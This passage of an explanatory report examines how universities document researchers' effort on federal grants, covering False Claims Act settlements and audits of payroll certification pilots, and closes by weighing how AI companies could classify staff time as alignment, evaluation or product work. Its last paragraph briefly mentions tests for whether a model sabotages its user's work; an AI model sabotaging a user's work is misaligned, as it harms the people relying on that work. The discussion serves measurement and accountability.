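| 400 | 0.75 points | 6 points | 6.05 points |
| 1,600 | 0.38 points | 6 points | 6.01 points |

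A strong correlation between estimates and logs doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool* compared clinicians' estimates of their after-hours work on patient records with times calculated from computer logs. The correlation was 0.99, yet the estimates were two to three times as high as the logged times. Such estimates would rank clinicians by workload very well but badly overstate how much they worked. The doctors surveyed for *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* also overestimated, by more than 5 hours on average, though they may have included email and other computer work that the logs left out.

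Individual errors also matter when someone relies on one person's answer or picks out the people with extreme answers. Robinson and colleagues found the largest overestimates among people who reported the longest weeks. Frazis and Stewart explain that this pattern would appear even if people who really work long hours were as accurate as everyone else, because anyone who overestimates is more likely to end up in the top group. Similarly, a company that counted everyone reporting more than 50 percent safety work as a safety researcher would include people with large upward errors.

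Asking the same person repeatedly does not always make the estimates more reliable. In *Mind the Gap* (Beller, Orgovan and colleagues, 2020), 81 Microsoft programmers rated their own productivity each day for five weeks. Logged computer activity explained about 9 percent of the variation in the ratings. The figure rose to 34 percent when the researchers allowed for each person's baseline. The programmers gave star ratings, not hours, but the results suggest that some people habitually answer high and others low. If professors estimate effort in the same way, averaging a professor's twelve monthly estimates would not remove that professor's habitual error.

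Errors in individual estimates are a bigger problem for universities than for AI companies. A university bills a grant for a particular professor's time, so on $90,000 of salary, an error of 15 percentage points changes the bill by $13,500. An AI company that publishes only an average can tolerate large individual errors, but the bias that the estimates share also biases the average.

### When rough estimates are good enough

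Estimates are easy to collect, and almost anyone can supply them. METR defends surveys for these reasons despite its own findings about self-reports. It adds that surveys are easy to run inside large AI companies and can cover questions that would otherwise be very hard to study. The federal rule on salary records also allows estimates. If the 400 researchers had no shared bias, their average would usually be within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and detailed logs could add little.

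A biased estimate can still answer a coarse question. An average of 26 percent with a bias of 6 points is good enough to distinguish a company that spends about a fifth of its researchers' time on safety from one that spends half. But it is too inaccurate to check a promise of 25 percent, because the company in the example would appear to have kept the promise when it had fallen 5 points short.

Comparisons between years can also be accurate despite a bias, if the bias stays the same. If the reported average rises from 26 to 31 percent and the bias is 6 points in both years, safety work grew by 5 points. But if the company announced a safety target between the two surveys, its researchers may have become more eager to report safety work, which could explain some or all of the increase.

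The Senegalese managers overstated their productive work as a whole, but the researchers judged the timesheets reliable for the relative time spent on different productive tasks. An AI company might likewise get an accurate estimate of the split between two kinds of safety evaluation, since a researcher has little reason to favor either. Estimates of the split between safety and product work are riskier because the company's reputation may depend on them.

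The researchers in Senegal also recommend a pilot study that compares timesheets with observation, so that later users can account for the difference. In the invented company, observers could follow 25 randomly chosen researchers and compare each person's true share with the share they reported. The average difference would estimate the shared bias with a standard error of 3 points. Subtracting this average from the survey result would reduce the company's typical error from about 6 points to about 3. The correction assumes that the observers classify the work correctly and that the 25 researchers fill in their reports as they would if nobody were watching.

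## What settlements over overstated effort show

Honest people misjudge their effort, and a university that overcharges a grant as a result normally refunds the difference. If the university knew that a reported effort percentage was wrong, or didn't care whether it was right, the government can sue under the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government money and rewards whistleblowers who expose them.

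Since 2003 the government has reached at least ten settlements that wholly or partly concerned researchers' effort, most of them under this law. None included a finding of liability, so the government's accounts of what happened are allegations that no court has tested.

| Institution and year | Payment | Who exposed the problem | How much concerned effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, 2003 | $5.5 million | Former employee of the research office | All the published examples |
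| Johns Hopkins, 2004 | About $2.7 million | Employee | Apparently all |
| Harvard and a teaching hospital, 2004 | $3.25 million | The institutions themselves | A part, of unknown size |
| Saint Louis University, 2008 | $1 million | Former dean | All |
| Yale, 2008 | $7.6 million | Unclear | One of two allegations |
| University of Florida, 2015 | $19.9 million | Internal and federal audits | One of three allegations |
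| University of North Texas Health Science Center, 2018 | $13.1 million | The university itself | All |
| Rice, 2020 | $3.8 million | Unclear | All, for graduate students |
| Harvard's public health school, 2020 | $1.4 million | The university itself | All |
| Scripps Research Institute, 2020 | $10 million | Former professor | All |

### How a wrong percentage becomes a false claim

The Act applies when someone makes a false claim for government money or creates a false record to support one. With research grants, the claim is usually the university's request for payment, and the effort report is a record that supports it. The falsehood has to matter to the decision to pay, and the university must have known about it. Under the Act, knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the truth and acting in "reckless disregard" of it. The government needn't prove intent to defraud, but an innocent mistake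 or ordinary carelessness isn't enough.

A 2021 case about student volunteers suggests what the government considers reckless. WCNC, a North Carolina television station, reported that two state universities had certified hours of tutoring and mentoring for AmeriCorps, a federal service program. According to the government, supervisors took seconds to approve hours that students claimed for holidays and weekends, and some certifications covered 16-hour days. The universities denied the allegations and paid a total of $515,000. An administrator who signed forty effort reports in a minute would invite the same accusation, although this case involved service hours rather than research effort.

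A university can owe much more if it knew it was overcharging. In the earlier example, the university overcharged a grant by $9,000. It owes only that amount if the mistake was honest, but if it knew, it could owe triple damages of $27,000, plus a penalty for each false claim. At the time of the Yale case the penalty was $5,500 to $11,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Yale University to Pay $7.6 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (2008). Six monthly requests for payment would add $33,000 to $66,000, and the penalties have more than doubled since.

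Settlements usually cost less than that. Yale paid $3.8 million in damages and another $3.8 million in penalties, and Rice also paid double the government's loss. Harvard's public health school, which reported its own problem, paid back only what it had allegedly overcharged. Reporting a problem doesn't guarantee such mild terms, though. Harvard and the hospital also came forward in the 2004 case but paid about 1.7 times the $1.9 million the government said Harvard had billed improperly.

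Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, or 25 to 30 percent if they pursue it alone. At Northwestern, Richard Schwiderski, who had worked in the grants office, received $907,500, or 16.5 percent. Since Congress widened the Act in 2009, a university can also be liable for knowingly keeping an overpayment, even one that began as an honest error.

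### More work than one person could do

*Accounting for Researchers' Time*, an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education (Brainard, 2004), describes a whistleblower's allegations about a researcher at Johns Hopkins. The whistleblower said the researcher had billed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for more than 100 percent of the researcher's available time, under grants from the mid-1990s for research on addiction. The researcher had also, the whistleblower said, promised that a grant would support work by other employees, who never did it. The settlement was for $2.1 million, on top of $587,000 that the institutions had already refunded. It came six years after the employee went to the authorities, according to a news report on the blog Psychwatch, *Johns Hopkins University settles Lawsuit for overbilling pychiatric research* (2004).

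Federal rules require a single record of all paid work, but Johns Hopkins pointed out that the researchers worked for a separate corporation, Bayview Physicians, whose accounts were not part of the university's central payroll system. An administrator who checked only the university's payroll could have missed the problem.

The government alleged that Northwestern overstated in grant applications how much effort its researchers could devote to the work, and knowingly failed to meet effort levels that the government required, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Northwestern University Will Pay $5.5 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (2003). Brainard adds that the university was accused of including time spent treating patients in the salaries it billed.

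Leaving patient care out of a doctor's total hours can double the charge to a grant. Suppose a doctor earns $200,000 in total, works 30 hours a week for a university and 30 in a clinic, and spends 15 of the university hours on a grant. Those 15 hours are half of the university hours but only a quarter of the total. If someone applies the 50 percent to the doctor's combined pay, the grant is charged $100,000 instead of $50,000.

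Neither universities nor federal officials were well placed to catch this kind of error. In 2000, nearly half of US medical schools were affiliated with separate clinical groups. A lawyer for universities told Brainard that NIH policy discouraged them from tracking salaries from several sources, and federal officials said they had no authority to audit the salaries the clinical groups paid.

More recent cases involve second jobs. The National Science Foundation inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a company that won a small-business research award although its principal investigator worked full-time for another company. The company agreed to pay $185,000 at first and up to $315,000 more. In 2024 the State University of New York's research foundation paid $313,574 to resolve claims that a scientist led three federal grants without disclosing a job at Wuhan University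 and funding from China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Research Foundation Pays $313,574 To Resolve Claims That University Research Scientist Failed* is mainly about the missing disclosures. It quotes an investigator on the importance of reporting effort but gives no figure for any shortfall in the scientist's work. No large settlement since 2020 appears to have been mainly about professors' effort percentages.

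### Duties that no grant would pay for

In the opposite case, a total adds up to exactly 100 percent because it leaves out some of the work. Thomas Burris, a former professor at Scripps, a biomedical research institute, said that its faculty had to cover their entire salaries from federal grants. They also taught, sat on committees and wrote applications for new grants. Writing new applications counts as overhead, so existing grants can't pay for it directly.

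Report on Research Compliance, a trade publication, describes Burris's 51-page complaint, which alleges that in 2012 Scripps charged all of his salary to four federal grants while he also worked on six new applications and resubmissions. Scripps asked its employees to sign effort forms every month but, according to Burris, never told them how to classify time spent on applications. He named 43 professors and a dean whose time Scripps had allegedly charged entirely to grants despite their other duties.

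Burris said he did not know the practice was wrong until he moved to Saint Louis University in 2013. That university had reached its own settlement five years earlier and accepted closer scrutiny in its annual audits. By the time he worked there, a proposal to charge close to 100 percent of someone's time to grants would trigger an investigation. This is a better test than checking that the percentages add up to 100, because a Scripps professor's form could pass that check and still omit a month of grant writing.

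Yale's professors had a similar incentive in the summer, when the university didn't pay their academic-year salaries and they could earn a salary only by charging effort to grants. The government alleged that some of them charged 100 percent of their summer effort to grants while doing significant unrelated work. It also alleged that researchers moved unrelated costs onto grants that were about to expire, because they would otherwise have had to return the unspent money. The settlement covered more than 6,000 grants from about 30 agencies, and the government didn't say how much of the $7.6 million related to summer pay. Yale acknowledged some errors, according to NBC Connecticut's *Ivy League Settles $7.6M "Mistakes"*. The University of Alabama in Huntsville warned its own staff in a memo that the pressures behind the Yale case were common to all colleges and universities.

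Andrew Balas, former dean of Saint Louis University's School of Public Health, alleged that some faculty members received inflated supplemental income because they overstated their time on federal grants. Insurance Journal (2008) reports that Balas received $190,000 of the settlement. His lawyer said the university had forced him out for refusing to go along with the billing. The university denied any scheme and said the dispute was about how to calculate reimbursement for extra time.

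### Percentages that followed a plan or a formula

Rice budgeted for graduate students in its research proposals and charged their stipends and tuition to the grants. Some of the students also taught, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rice University pays to resolve claims it defrauded federal grant program* (2020), the grants paid for part of their teaching time too. The alleged practice lasted almost 12 years. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, a Rice spokesman said the university's administrators strongly believed they had complied with the rules.

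In 2020 the University of North Carolina paid more than $4.5 million after reporting several accounting errors, including salaries inadvertently charged to awards that had already ended, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Most of the errors had little to do with how people divided their time.

At Harvard's public health school, Professor Donna Spiegelman and her team provided statistical support to many research projects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Agrees to Pay Over $1.3 Million to Resolve Allegations* alleges that they reported their time as evenly divided among the grants they supported, without accounting for the time they actually spent on each. It also alleges that Spiegelman overstated some of her effort on a separate grant for AIDS relief.

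Suppose a statistician earning $100,000 supports five grants and charges 20 percent of that salary to each, but spends 60 percent of their time on one and 10 percent on each of the others. The total effort and total salary charged are both correct. But four of the grants have each paid $10,000 too much, and the university can't offset those overcharges against the undercharge to the fifth.

Spiegelman denied wrongdoing. Her lawyer told The Harvard Crimson that the team worked on so many grants at once that nobody could separate the individual contributions, and that the school had approved the even split for years. The lawyer also said Spiegelman had urged administrators to bring their reporting practices into line with NIH's. The government's account partly supports the complaint about management. The government alleged that the school "knew or should have known" about the overcharging and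 had failed to review her past timekeeping promptly, although people had raised questions for several years.

An even split is a reasonable guess when there is no better information, but it shouldn't become permanent. An AI developer might be tempted to use one for engineers who maintain software shared by safety and product teams.

### Missing knowledge and missing records

In Harvard's 2004 case, doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center worked on aging research under grants that NIH had awarded to Harvard. The hospital billed Harvard, which paid and then charged NIH. The government alleged that these charges included the salaries of doctors who hadn't worked on the largest grant, and of one who hadn't met that grant's 75 percent effort requirement. LawFuel (2004), which published the prosecutors' announcement, also lists charges for equipment, research animals and scientists who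 didn't meet a citizenship requirement. NIH allowed the billing arrangement, but it meant that Harvard relied on the hospital's account of who had done the work.

The University of Florida's payment is the largest in the table but the weakest evidence that people exaggerated their time. The government contended that the university had charged hundreds of grants for salaries without documents to support the claimed effort, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *University of Florida Agrees to Pay $19.875 Million to Settle False Claims*. An employee whose records are missing may still have done all the work. The settlement also covered administrative costs and allegedly inflated charges for an affiliate's services.

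In *Federal Settlement Comes Long After UF Overhauls Its Research Accounting System* (2015), the University of Florida said that an internal audit in 2006 first revealed weaknesses in how researchers confirmed their salary charges. It blamed the rapid growth of its research and a difficult switch to a new accounting system, and called the errors unintentional. The settlement covers a period that ran to 2010, so the university did not fix the weaknesses quickly after finding them.

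The University of North Texas Health Science Center's case was entirely about effort. The center told the government that from January 2011 to February 2016 it had failed to ensure that staff certified effort reports accurately and on time. It had also received salary money that didn't match the reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *University of North Texas Health Science Center to Pay $13 Million* (2018). The center's internal review covered about 120 NIH-funded projects, DFW501c reported. The government didn't publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $13 million settlement was for work that people didn't do and how much was for late or faulty paperwork.

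In *False Claims Act Alert*, the law firm Jones Day suggested that the payment might have been larger if a whistleblower had exposed the problem first.

### Confusing rules or fraud

Universities argue that much of this reflects confusion about the rules. COGR, the association of research institutions, counted more than ten research administration settlements above $1 million from 2003 to 2006, at least seven of which involved effort. It accepted that universities were responsible for violations caused by poor management. But it complained that the rules didn't specify who had "suitable means of verification" of an effort report, or how soon after the work someone had to complete it. COGR argued that where the rules left such choices to universities, auditors shouldn't fault those that had set reasonable policies and followed them.

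University officials told Brainard that the rules also suited academic work poorly, partly because researchers' hours vary from week to week. Jean Augustine, who directed the federal health department's cost policy office, replied that universities needed to explain the problem more clearly.

Confusion is a plausible explanation for some cases. Burris said he hadn't known the rule about grant applications, and Jones Day lists misunderstanding of the rules among the reasons for inaccurate reports. But confusion is a poor explanation for billing more than 100 percent of someone's time. It also doesn't excuse an institution that keeps a convenient practice after its staff have questioned it, as the government alleged at Harvard and Balas alleged at Saint Louis.

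If confusion were the only cause, universities would probably undercharge grants about as often as they overcharge them. We can't use the settlements to check this, because the government doesn't sue universities for undercharging. But the incentives at Yale and Scripps favored overcharging, and would have even if every professor had been honest.

Several institutions also stressed that they had done the research. Saint Louis said its researchers completed all the work for which they were reimbursed, and Williams, the dean of Harvard's public health school, wrote that nobody disputed the quality of the findings. Completing good research matters to patients and other scientists, but it doesn't show whether the government paid the right share of a salary, because a talented researcher could finish a project in half the promised time and still have overcharged for it.

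### Why the cases can't give a rate

The sums look small next to the universities' research funding. Yale's $3.8 million in damages was about 0.13 percent of the almost $3 billion in federal grants it received over the period. The University of Florida said its whole settlement was about 2 percent of its funding from the federal health department. Scripps said its "accounting discrepancy" averaged less than half a percent of its federal grant funding per year. Burris, however, estimated that Scripps had overcharged grants by 20 to 50 percent for time spent on applications.

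These percentages measure different things. Yale's includes improper cost transfers, and Florida's includes charges unrelated to effort. The institutions' figures compare a negotiated sum with all of their funding, much of which paid for equipment and supplies. Burris was estimating an overcharge for researchers' time, and he stood to gain from a large settlement.

The cases are also a very unrepresentative sample, because they came to light only when an employee complained, an auditor investigated or a university reported itself. Jones Day found only a few published settlements over effort in the ten years before 2018. The small number could mean that serious inflation is rare, or that it is hard to prove when the only record is a percentage the researcher supplied. Estimating how common it is would require checking a random sample of salary charges, including some at universities that nobody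 has accused.

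## What audits found when universities replaced effort reports

Federal auditors have also checked salary charges at universities that nobody had accused of fraud. In the 2000s the National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General reviewed effort reporting at the universities that received the most NSF money. Its *Audits & Reviews*, published in September 2008, describes two of these reviews.

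At the University of California, San Diego, staff had certified more than 60 percent of a $1.2 million sample of salary charges after the university's own deadline. Some effort reports had no proper confirmation. At Vanderbilt University, principal investigators had not approved 12 of 68 sampled reports within six months of the end of the period they covered. Another 41 had no date, so Vanderbilt could show approval within six months for only 15. Five of the 30 Vanderbilt employees the auditors interviewed said they had worked 10 to 50 percent less on NSF grants than their effort reports showed.

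The auditors wanted both universities to train their staff better and monitor the process. Many universities wanted to abolish the forms.

### The case against effort reports

The Federal Demonstration Partnership is a group of federal agencies and research institutions that has tested ways to cut grant paperwork since 1986. Its members were already looking for a better way to confirm salaries in January 2003, and many raised concerns at a meeting that month, according to *MIT Payroll Certification* (2003). The partnership proposed payroll certification in January 2011. *The University of California at Riverside's Pilot Payroll Certification System* (2017), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, lists the partnership's main reasons: effort is difficult to measure, effort reports provide little control over spending, and the systems that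 produce them can be expensive.

Evidence on people's estimates of their own time supports the claim about measurement, but payroll certification doesn't make effort easier to measure. The person certifying judges whether a salary was reasonable for the work, which is vaguer than an estimate of effort, easier to give, and harder to prove wrong.

One argument against effort reports as a control is that they arrive too late to prevent mistakes. The useful checks come earlier, when an administrator sets up the charge, when software flags a salary split that exceeds 100 percent, and when someone compares the grant's monthly spending with its budget. Kennedy called effort reporting a "bolt-on" that added no value to these checks, and argued that payroll systems had improved greatly in the thirty years since the government wrote the rules.

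Under Kennedy's alternative, an administrator would enter a person's planned salary split, and everyone would normally assume it was valid until the principal investigator changed it. This saves work if investigators report changes promptly, but otherwise the records just show the plan, much as they did when Harvard's researchers copied the printed percentage in the 1960s.

Effort reporting involved a lot of paperwork. Michigan Technological University sent out about 7,000 effort reports a year. The University of Georgia, which asked for them monthly, processed more than 33,000, according to UGA's *Certifying Project Payroll for Business Managers*.

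### How payroll certification works

Unlike an effort report, which covers one person, a payroll certification covers one grant and everyone it pays. The University of California, Riverside, which adopted the method in April 2011, used these steps:

1. As under effort reporting, an administrator enters the planned salary split in the payroll system, which charges the grant automatically.
2. The principal investigator can check a monthly report online and ask for corrections.
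3. When the grant's budget period ends, usually after a year, the system asks the investigator to review a list of everyone the grant paid. The list gives the salary charged for each person, any adjustments, and the charge as a percentage of the person's total salary.
4. The investigator signs a statement that the salaries are "appropriate and reasonable in relation to work performed."
5. If nobody signs within 45 days, university policy is to move the salaries off the grant.

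UC Riverside issued about 4,000 payroll certifications between April 2011 and June 2016. Its *Payroll Certification Audit Update* (2016) estimates that the university would otherwise have issued about 24,000 effort reports. The work may not have fallen as much as the number of forms, because each certification covers several people and a longer period, and an investigator who checked every salary carefully would need more time per form. The audits did not measure how many hours researchers saved.

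The method also makes some errors harder to notice. Suppose a technician earns $60,000, and two grants each pay half. The technician spends 70 percent of the year on the first grant and 30 percent on the second, so the second grant pays $30,000 for $18,000 worth of work. The investigator on the first grant gets extra help and has no reason to complain. The investigator on the second sees a charge for half a salary, as planned, and may not know how much time the technician spent on the first. On an effort report, the technician would have to list both percentages, but the error would show only if the technician estimated them well.

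### How the auditors tested the pilots

Four universities tried payroll certification under the partnership's proposal, and OMB asked the inspectors general of NSF and HHS to audit them. The NSF auditors reviewed George Mason University and Michigan Tech, and the HHS auditors reviewed the University of California campuses at Irvine and Riverside. The auditors mainly wanted to know whether federal money was at greater risk once nobody certified 100 percent of each person's effort.

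At each of the three universities where they could draw a sample, the auditors examined 180 payroll transactions from January 2010 to March 2013. That period covered the end of effort reporting and the start of the pilot. They took 30 transactions from each of four groups they considered risky, such as charges to expired grants, and 60 from all the rest. Risky transactions are therefore overrepresented in the raw counts, so the estimates in this table weight each group by its size.

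| University | Salaries in the period | Problems in sample | Under effort reports | Under payroll certification | Estimated share of all transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason | $11.9 million | 21 of 180 | 2 | 19 | 15% |
| Michigan Tech | $9.6 million | 8 of 180 | 6 | 2 | 4% |
| Riverside | $17.2 million | 129 of 180 | 89 | 40 | 71% |
| Irvine | Not established | No sample | – | – | – |

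A "problem" could be anything from a late signature to a salary that a grant should never have paid.

### George Mason and Michigan Tech

George Mason's main failure was late certification. Sixty annual forms covered the 94 sampled transactions that needed payroll certification, and investigators had returned 11 of those forms late, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Labor Effort Reporting under the Federal Demonstration Project's Pilot Payroll Certification Program* (2015). The average delay was 224 days and the longest was 706.

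These delays are counted from a deadline that was already 120 days after the end of the year. With an average delay, an investigator would confirm work from the first month of the certified year almost two years after doing it. University policy was to move the salaries off the grant when a form missed the deadline, but the auditors found no case in which George Mason had credited the money back to NSF. The university explained that it had been counting 60 days from when the investigator received the form. This did not match its written policy, so the auditors kept the finding.

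George Mason had added a check to make up for the less frequent signatures. Every two months, a department administrator was supposed to compare the grant's charges with the supporting documents. The auditors looked at 14 of these reconciliations and found that staff had completed only two correctly. Of the rest, nine lacked one or both required signatures, two were certified late, and one was certified before the period ended.

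By contrast, none of the 30 effort reports in the sample was late. The old system had two small errors. In one, the university moved $480 onto an NSF grant shortly before the grant expired, with no evidence that anyone had done the extra work. The Yale settlement involved the same temptation to use up expiring money, on a much larger scale.

Michigan Tech, by contrast, had fewer problems under payroll certification, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Labor Effort Reporting under the Federal Demonstration Partnership's Pilot Payroll Certification* (2015). In 68 transactions under effort reporting, the auditors found five reports that were 4 to 246 days late and one with no signature. The university blamed the lateness partly on the number of forms. In 112 transactions under payroll certification, every form was signed and on time. The only two problems were salary changes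 that staff had recorded in emails or handwritten notes instead of on the required documents.

Having fewer forms evidently helped Michigan Tech but not George Mason. The auditors blamed the problems at both universities on staff not following university policies, rather than on the design of payroll certification. They still saw a risk in the design, because an investigator couldn't see what else an employee had worked on. Both universities had that information in their payroll systems, and the auditors suggested showing it to whoever signed the certification.

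Michigan Tech also had better evidence to support its annual forms. Hourly staff and students, who filled in timesheets every two weeks, accounted for 85 percent of its salary charges to NSF. At George Mason, such timesheets supported only 6 percent of the charges. NSF accepted Michigan Tech's corrections in December 2015 (Ray, 2015, *Resolution of NSF OIG Audit Report No. 15-1-023*).

### Why the auditors could not assess Irvine

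The Irvine audit ended before the auditors had examined any salaries. Irvine's accounting records showed $495.1 million in spending on 666 federal awards, but the university had reported $491.3 million to the government. It couldn't reconcile the $3.8 million difference, partly because it had not tracked the many adjustments it made each quarter. These figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's December 2014 report, *The University of California at Irvine's Pilot Payroll Certification System*, and the auditors' slides in COGR's *HHS & NSF Audits of FDP Payroll Certification Pilots*.

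The gap was less than 1 percent of the total. But the auditors needed a complete list of salary transactions before they could draw a random sample, and they couldn't tell what was missing from Irvine's list. An AI developer would have the same problem if it invited someone to check its researchers' time records but couldn't produce a complete list of researchers.

Irvine disagreed with both recommendations, which were to reconcile the accounts and to fix the system that produced them. The government recorded both as implemented in March 2022, more than seven years later.

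### Riverside and its rebuttal

At Riverside, the HHS auditors faulted both the old system and the new one. Their complaint about the old one was that its effort reports listed each grant separately but combined everything else under "all other activities." If a professor reported 30 percent on a grant and 70 percent on everything else, the auditors couldn't check the teaching part of the 70 percent against the registrar's course records, or the administrative part against an organization chart. They classified 83 transactions as "at risk" for this reason. Six more had no effort report.

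Riverside replied that the rules allowed the category and that earlier auditors, including the same inspector general's office in 1998, had never objected to it. Riverside has a good case, since the government relaxed the rules in 1982 to let universities group work outside grants this way. The auditors answered that they still did not have enough information to verify the percentages.

Without the 83 disputed transactions, Riverside's total falls from 129 problems to 46, of which 40 arose under payroll certification. The 83 also account for two-thirds of the dollars in the sample that the auditors called "at risk", meaning they couldn't confirm the charges. Their headline estimate, that $11.7 million of Riverside's $17.2 million in salaries was at risk, therefore depends heavily on how they read one line on a form. Riverside wrote in its letter that the auditors did not ask for any money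 back.

The auditors criticized payroll certification because the investigator had too little information to make the statement on the form. Monthly reports were available, but reading them was optional. One investigator told the auditors he reviewed his carefully, and another didn't bother with them very much. Some said it was difficult to change a planned salary charge, or that the university didn't let them. The auditors saw no changes except transfers between accounts, and concluded that the original estimates had become the final charges.

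The 40 problems fell into five groups:

- In 12 cases, the investigator who signed had charged none of their own salary to the grant, and Riverside had no other evidence that they had worked on it.
- In 12 cases, a grant paid directly for administrative or clerical staff, whom universities normally cover through overhead.
- Nine adjustments made after Riverside had reported its spending didn't match the signed forms.
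- Six transfers between accounts lacked documents or a supervisor's approval. One investigator had moved salary from one grant to another to cover a shortfall and then certified it.
- One charge had no certification.

Riverside contested much of this. It said the 12 investigators had contributed their time without charging for it, and that 11 of the 12 supposed administrators were directly involved in research. It also pointed to controls outside the annual form, such as monthly reviews of department accounts and progress reports to the National Institutes of Health that listed each participant's effort. Payroll staff checked for salary splits above 100 percent, and the audit had found none. The auditors replied that Riverside had not supplied evidence for several of these claims. In one case, a person whose duties included washing dishes and keeping inventory had more than 90 percent of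 their salary charged directly to federal grants.

Riverside accepted only one of the auditors' twelve recommendations, but it was more self-critical in an internal memo. In August 2016 it told payroll staff that departments' documents for salary charges and transfers had been inconsistent. Writing "per PI" was no longer enough to show that a principal investigator had approved a transfer, nor was "to correct an error" enough to explain one. The university also planned to let investigators see how payroll had divided each employee's full salary, which was close to what the auditors wanted.

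The strongest evidence for effort reports came from two charges the auditors caught under the old system. California normally paid Riverside's department chairs. When the state ordered unpaid leave, one chair drew salary from a federal health grant to replace the lost wages, but the chair's effort report showed no extra work on that grant. In the second case, a professor used grant money to get out of teaching a course, but no effort report supported the larger charge to the grant.

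The auditors said they couldn't have found either charge under payroll certification. An effort report gives a percentage to compare with the payroll charge, and a mismatch is a warning. A payroll certification starts from the payroll charge, so the certified amount will normally match it whether or not the work was done.

Riverside's poor result doesn't show that it was managed much worse than the universities NSF audited. NSF grants there mostly supported graduate students, who usually worked on one grant at a time. At George Mason, 78 percent of the employees charged to NSF had all their pay for a pay period on a single NSF grant, as did 73 percent at Michigan Tech. Charging a whole salary to one grant leaves little room for error. Riverside's researchers often split their time among several health grants, teaching and other duties. In *OIG Panel Session*, the moderator's notes from a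 discussion with two of the auditors, Mosley (2018) accepts this difference for the pilot universities but denies that NSF grants are so simple everywhere.

### Documents and actual work

The auditors tested whether documents supported the salary charges. They interviewed some employees but had no diaries, computer logs or observers' notes showing how people had spent their time.

This means the counts can miss incorrect charges and include correct ones. If a professor spent 20 percent effort on a grant but promptly signed a form for the planned 30 percent, the charge would pass unless something else looked odd. A colleague who did spend 30 percent, but signed an accurate form eight months late, would appear among the problems. Late signatures make errors more likely, but George Mason's 19 late transactions could all have been for work that people did.

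Vanderbilt's interviews came closer to testing accuracy, because the auditors asked people about their effort and compared the answers with their signed reports. If the 30 people were typical, about one in six had certified noticeably too much effort. But their answers were also after-the-fact estimates, and some may have been reluctant to admit to a federal auditor that their forms were wrong.

So the audits can't show whether payroll certification or effort reporting produces more accurate charges. Researchers could have tested this during the pilots by having a random group keep daily records and comparing those records with both kinds of form. The inspectors general planned a joint report comparing the four universities, but they don't appear to have published one.

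### How universities document pay now

The government's new rules, the Uniform Guidance, took effect in December 2014, two weeks after the Irvine report and before the auditors had published the other three. They made room for payroll certification by dropping the old list of example methods, but kept the requirements for a review after the work and a 100 percent total. The HHS Office of Inspector General later said that Riverside's system, as audited, wouldn't meet the new rules either, because Riverside hadn't shown that it corrected its estimates.

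All four pilot universities kept payroll certification, according to Mosley, and by 2018 more were switching. Both inspectors general accepted that universities could use alternatives to effort reports if strong internal controls supported the charges. The University of Georgia began its change in July 2018 and expected to cut its 33,000 yearly certifications by more than 90 percent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison followed in August 2022, and its investigators now certify compensation instead of a percentage of time, according to its *Implementing an improved alternative to effort reporting* (2022). The University of North Carolina at Charlotte expected to cut its reports by about half, according to its *Grant Payroll Certification*.

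A university that replaces effort reports with payroll certification still knows how it divided each researcher's salary, but it may no longer collect any statement of how the researcher divided their time. Payroll certification would be a poor model for an AI developer that wants to know what share of its researchers' time goes to safety, since a researcher's salary usually comes from one employer and doesn't depend on the kind of work.

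Other universities still use effort reports. Catholic University asks for them twice a year, and its grants office stops processing expense paperwork for anyone who misses the deadline.

Auditors and universities still disagree about how much detail the records need. At the 2018 panel, the HHS auditors stressed the importance of documenting all of a person's activities. Mosley, who ran Yale's office for sponsored projects, replied that any duty to account separately for teaching and service was "hotly contested."

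## Sorting AI researchers' work into alignment, evaluation and product

A federal grant has an account number and a written scope, so a professor and an auditor who disagree about whether a week of work belonged to the grant can check the proposal that the agency funded. At an AI company, "safety" has no account number or agreed scope. Two honest researchers can spend the same week on the same task and record it differently, and they have no document they can use to decide which of them is right.

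Company statements tend to be too broad to help sort this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them, informing the public about them and advocating for regulation. Those efforts could include the hours of lobbyists and press officers, who do neither alignment nor evaluation work. One example the essay links to is the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Because Anthropic sells Claude, the hours staff spend writing the constitution could reasonably go under alignment, product or both.

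### Tasks that fit more than one category

Training a model to follow instructions is the standard example of shared-purpose work. An AI agent that misunderstands a request to clear out old test files could delete a company's records, so teaching it to do what the user meant is clearly alignment work. That ability is also a large part of what customers pay for. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a common argument that alignment has in practice become "business alignment," which means matching people's preferences about tasks such as summarizing and completing code.

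An alignment method can also speed up AI research. Constitutional AI trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles, which reduces the need for people to rate answers. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from 2023, cites this reduction, along with AI coding tools, as an early sign that AI was starting to accelerate AI research. A researcher who spent a month improving the method could truthfully describe the month as alignment work or as work to make model development cheaper.

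Testing for dangerous abilities before a release can be hard to classify, because the results can lead a company to add safeguards or delay the model, but many of these abilities are also useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, meaning that it scored too high for them to measure further improvement. Someone then has to write harder tests, which is evaluation work, but a high score on them could also help to sell the model to security firms. Similarly, Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.5 included a staff survey about whether the model could "completely automate a junior ML researcher," and a yes would be both a safety warning and a selling point.

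Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on tests of AI research ability for marketing and recruiting, and warn that companies may leave out weak ones. Tests for misbehavior, such as whether a model sabotages its user's work, are more plausibly evaluation alone, because a bad result would make the product look worse. But a company might still run them partly to reassure customers.

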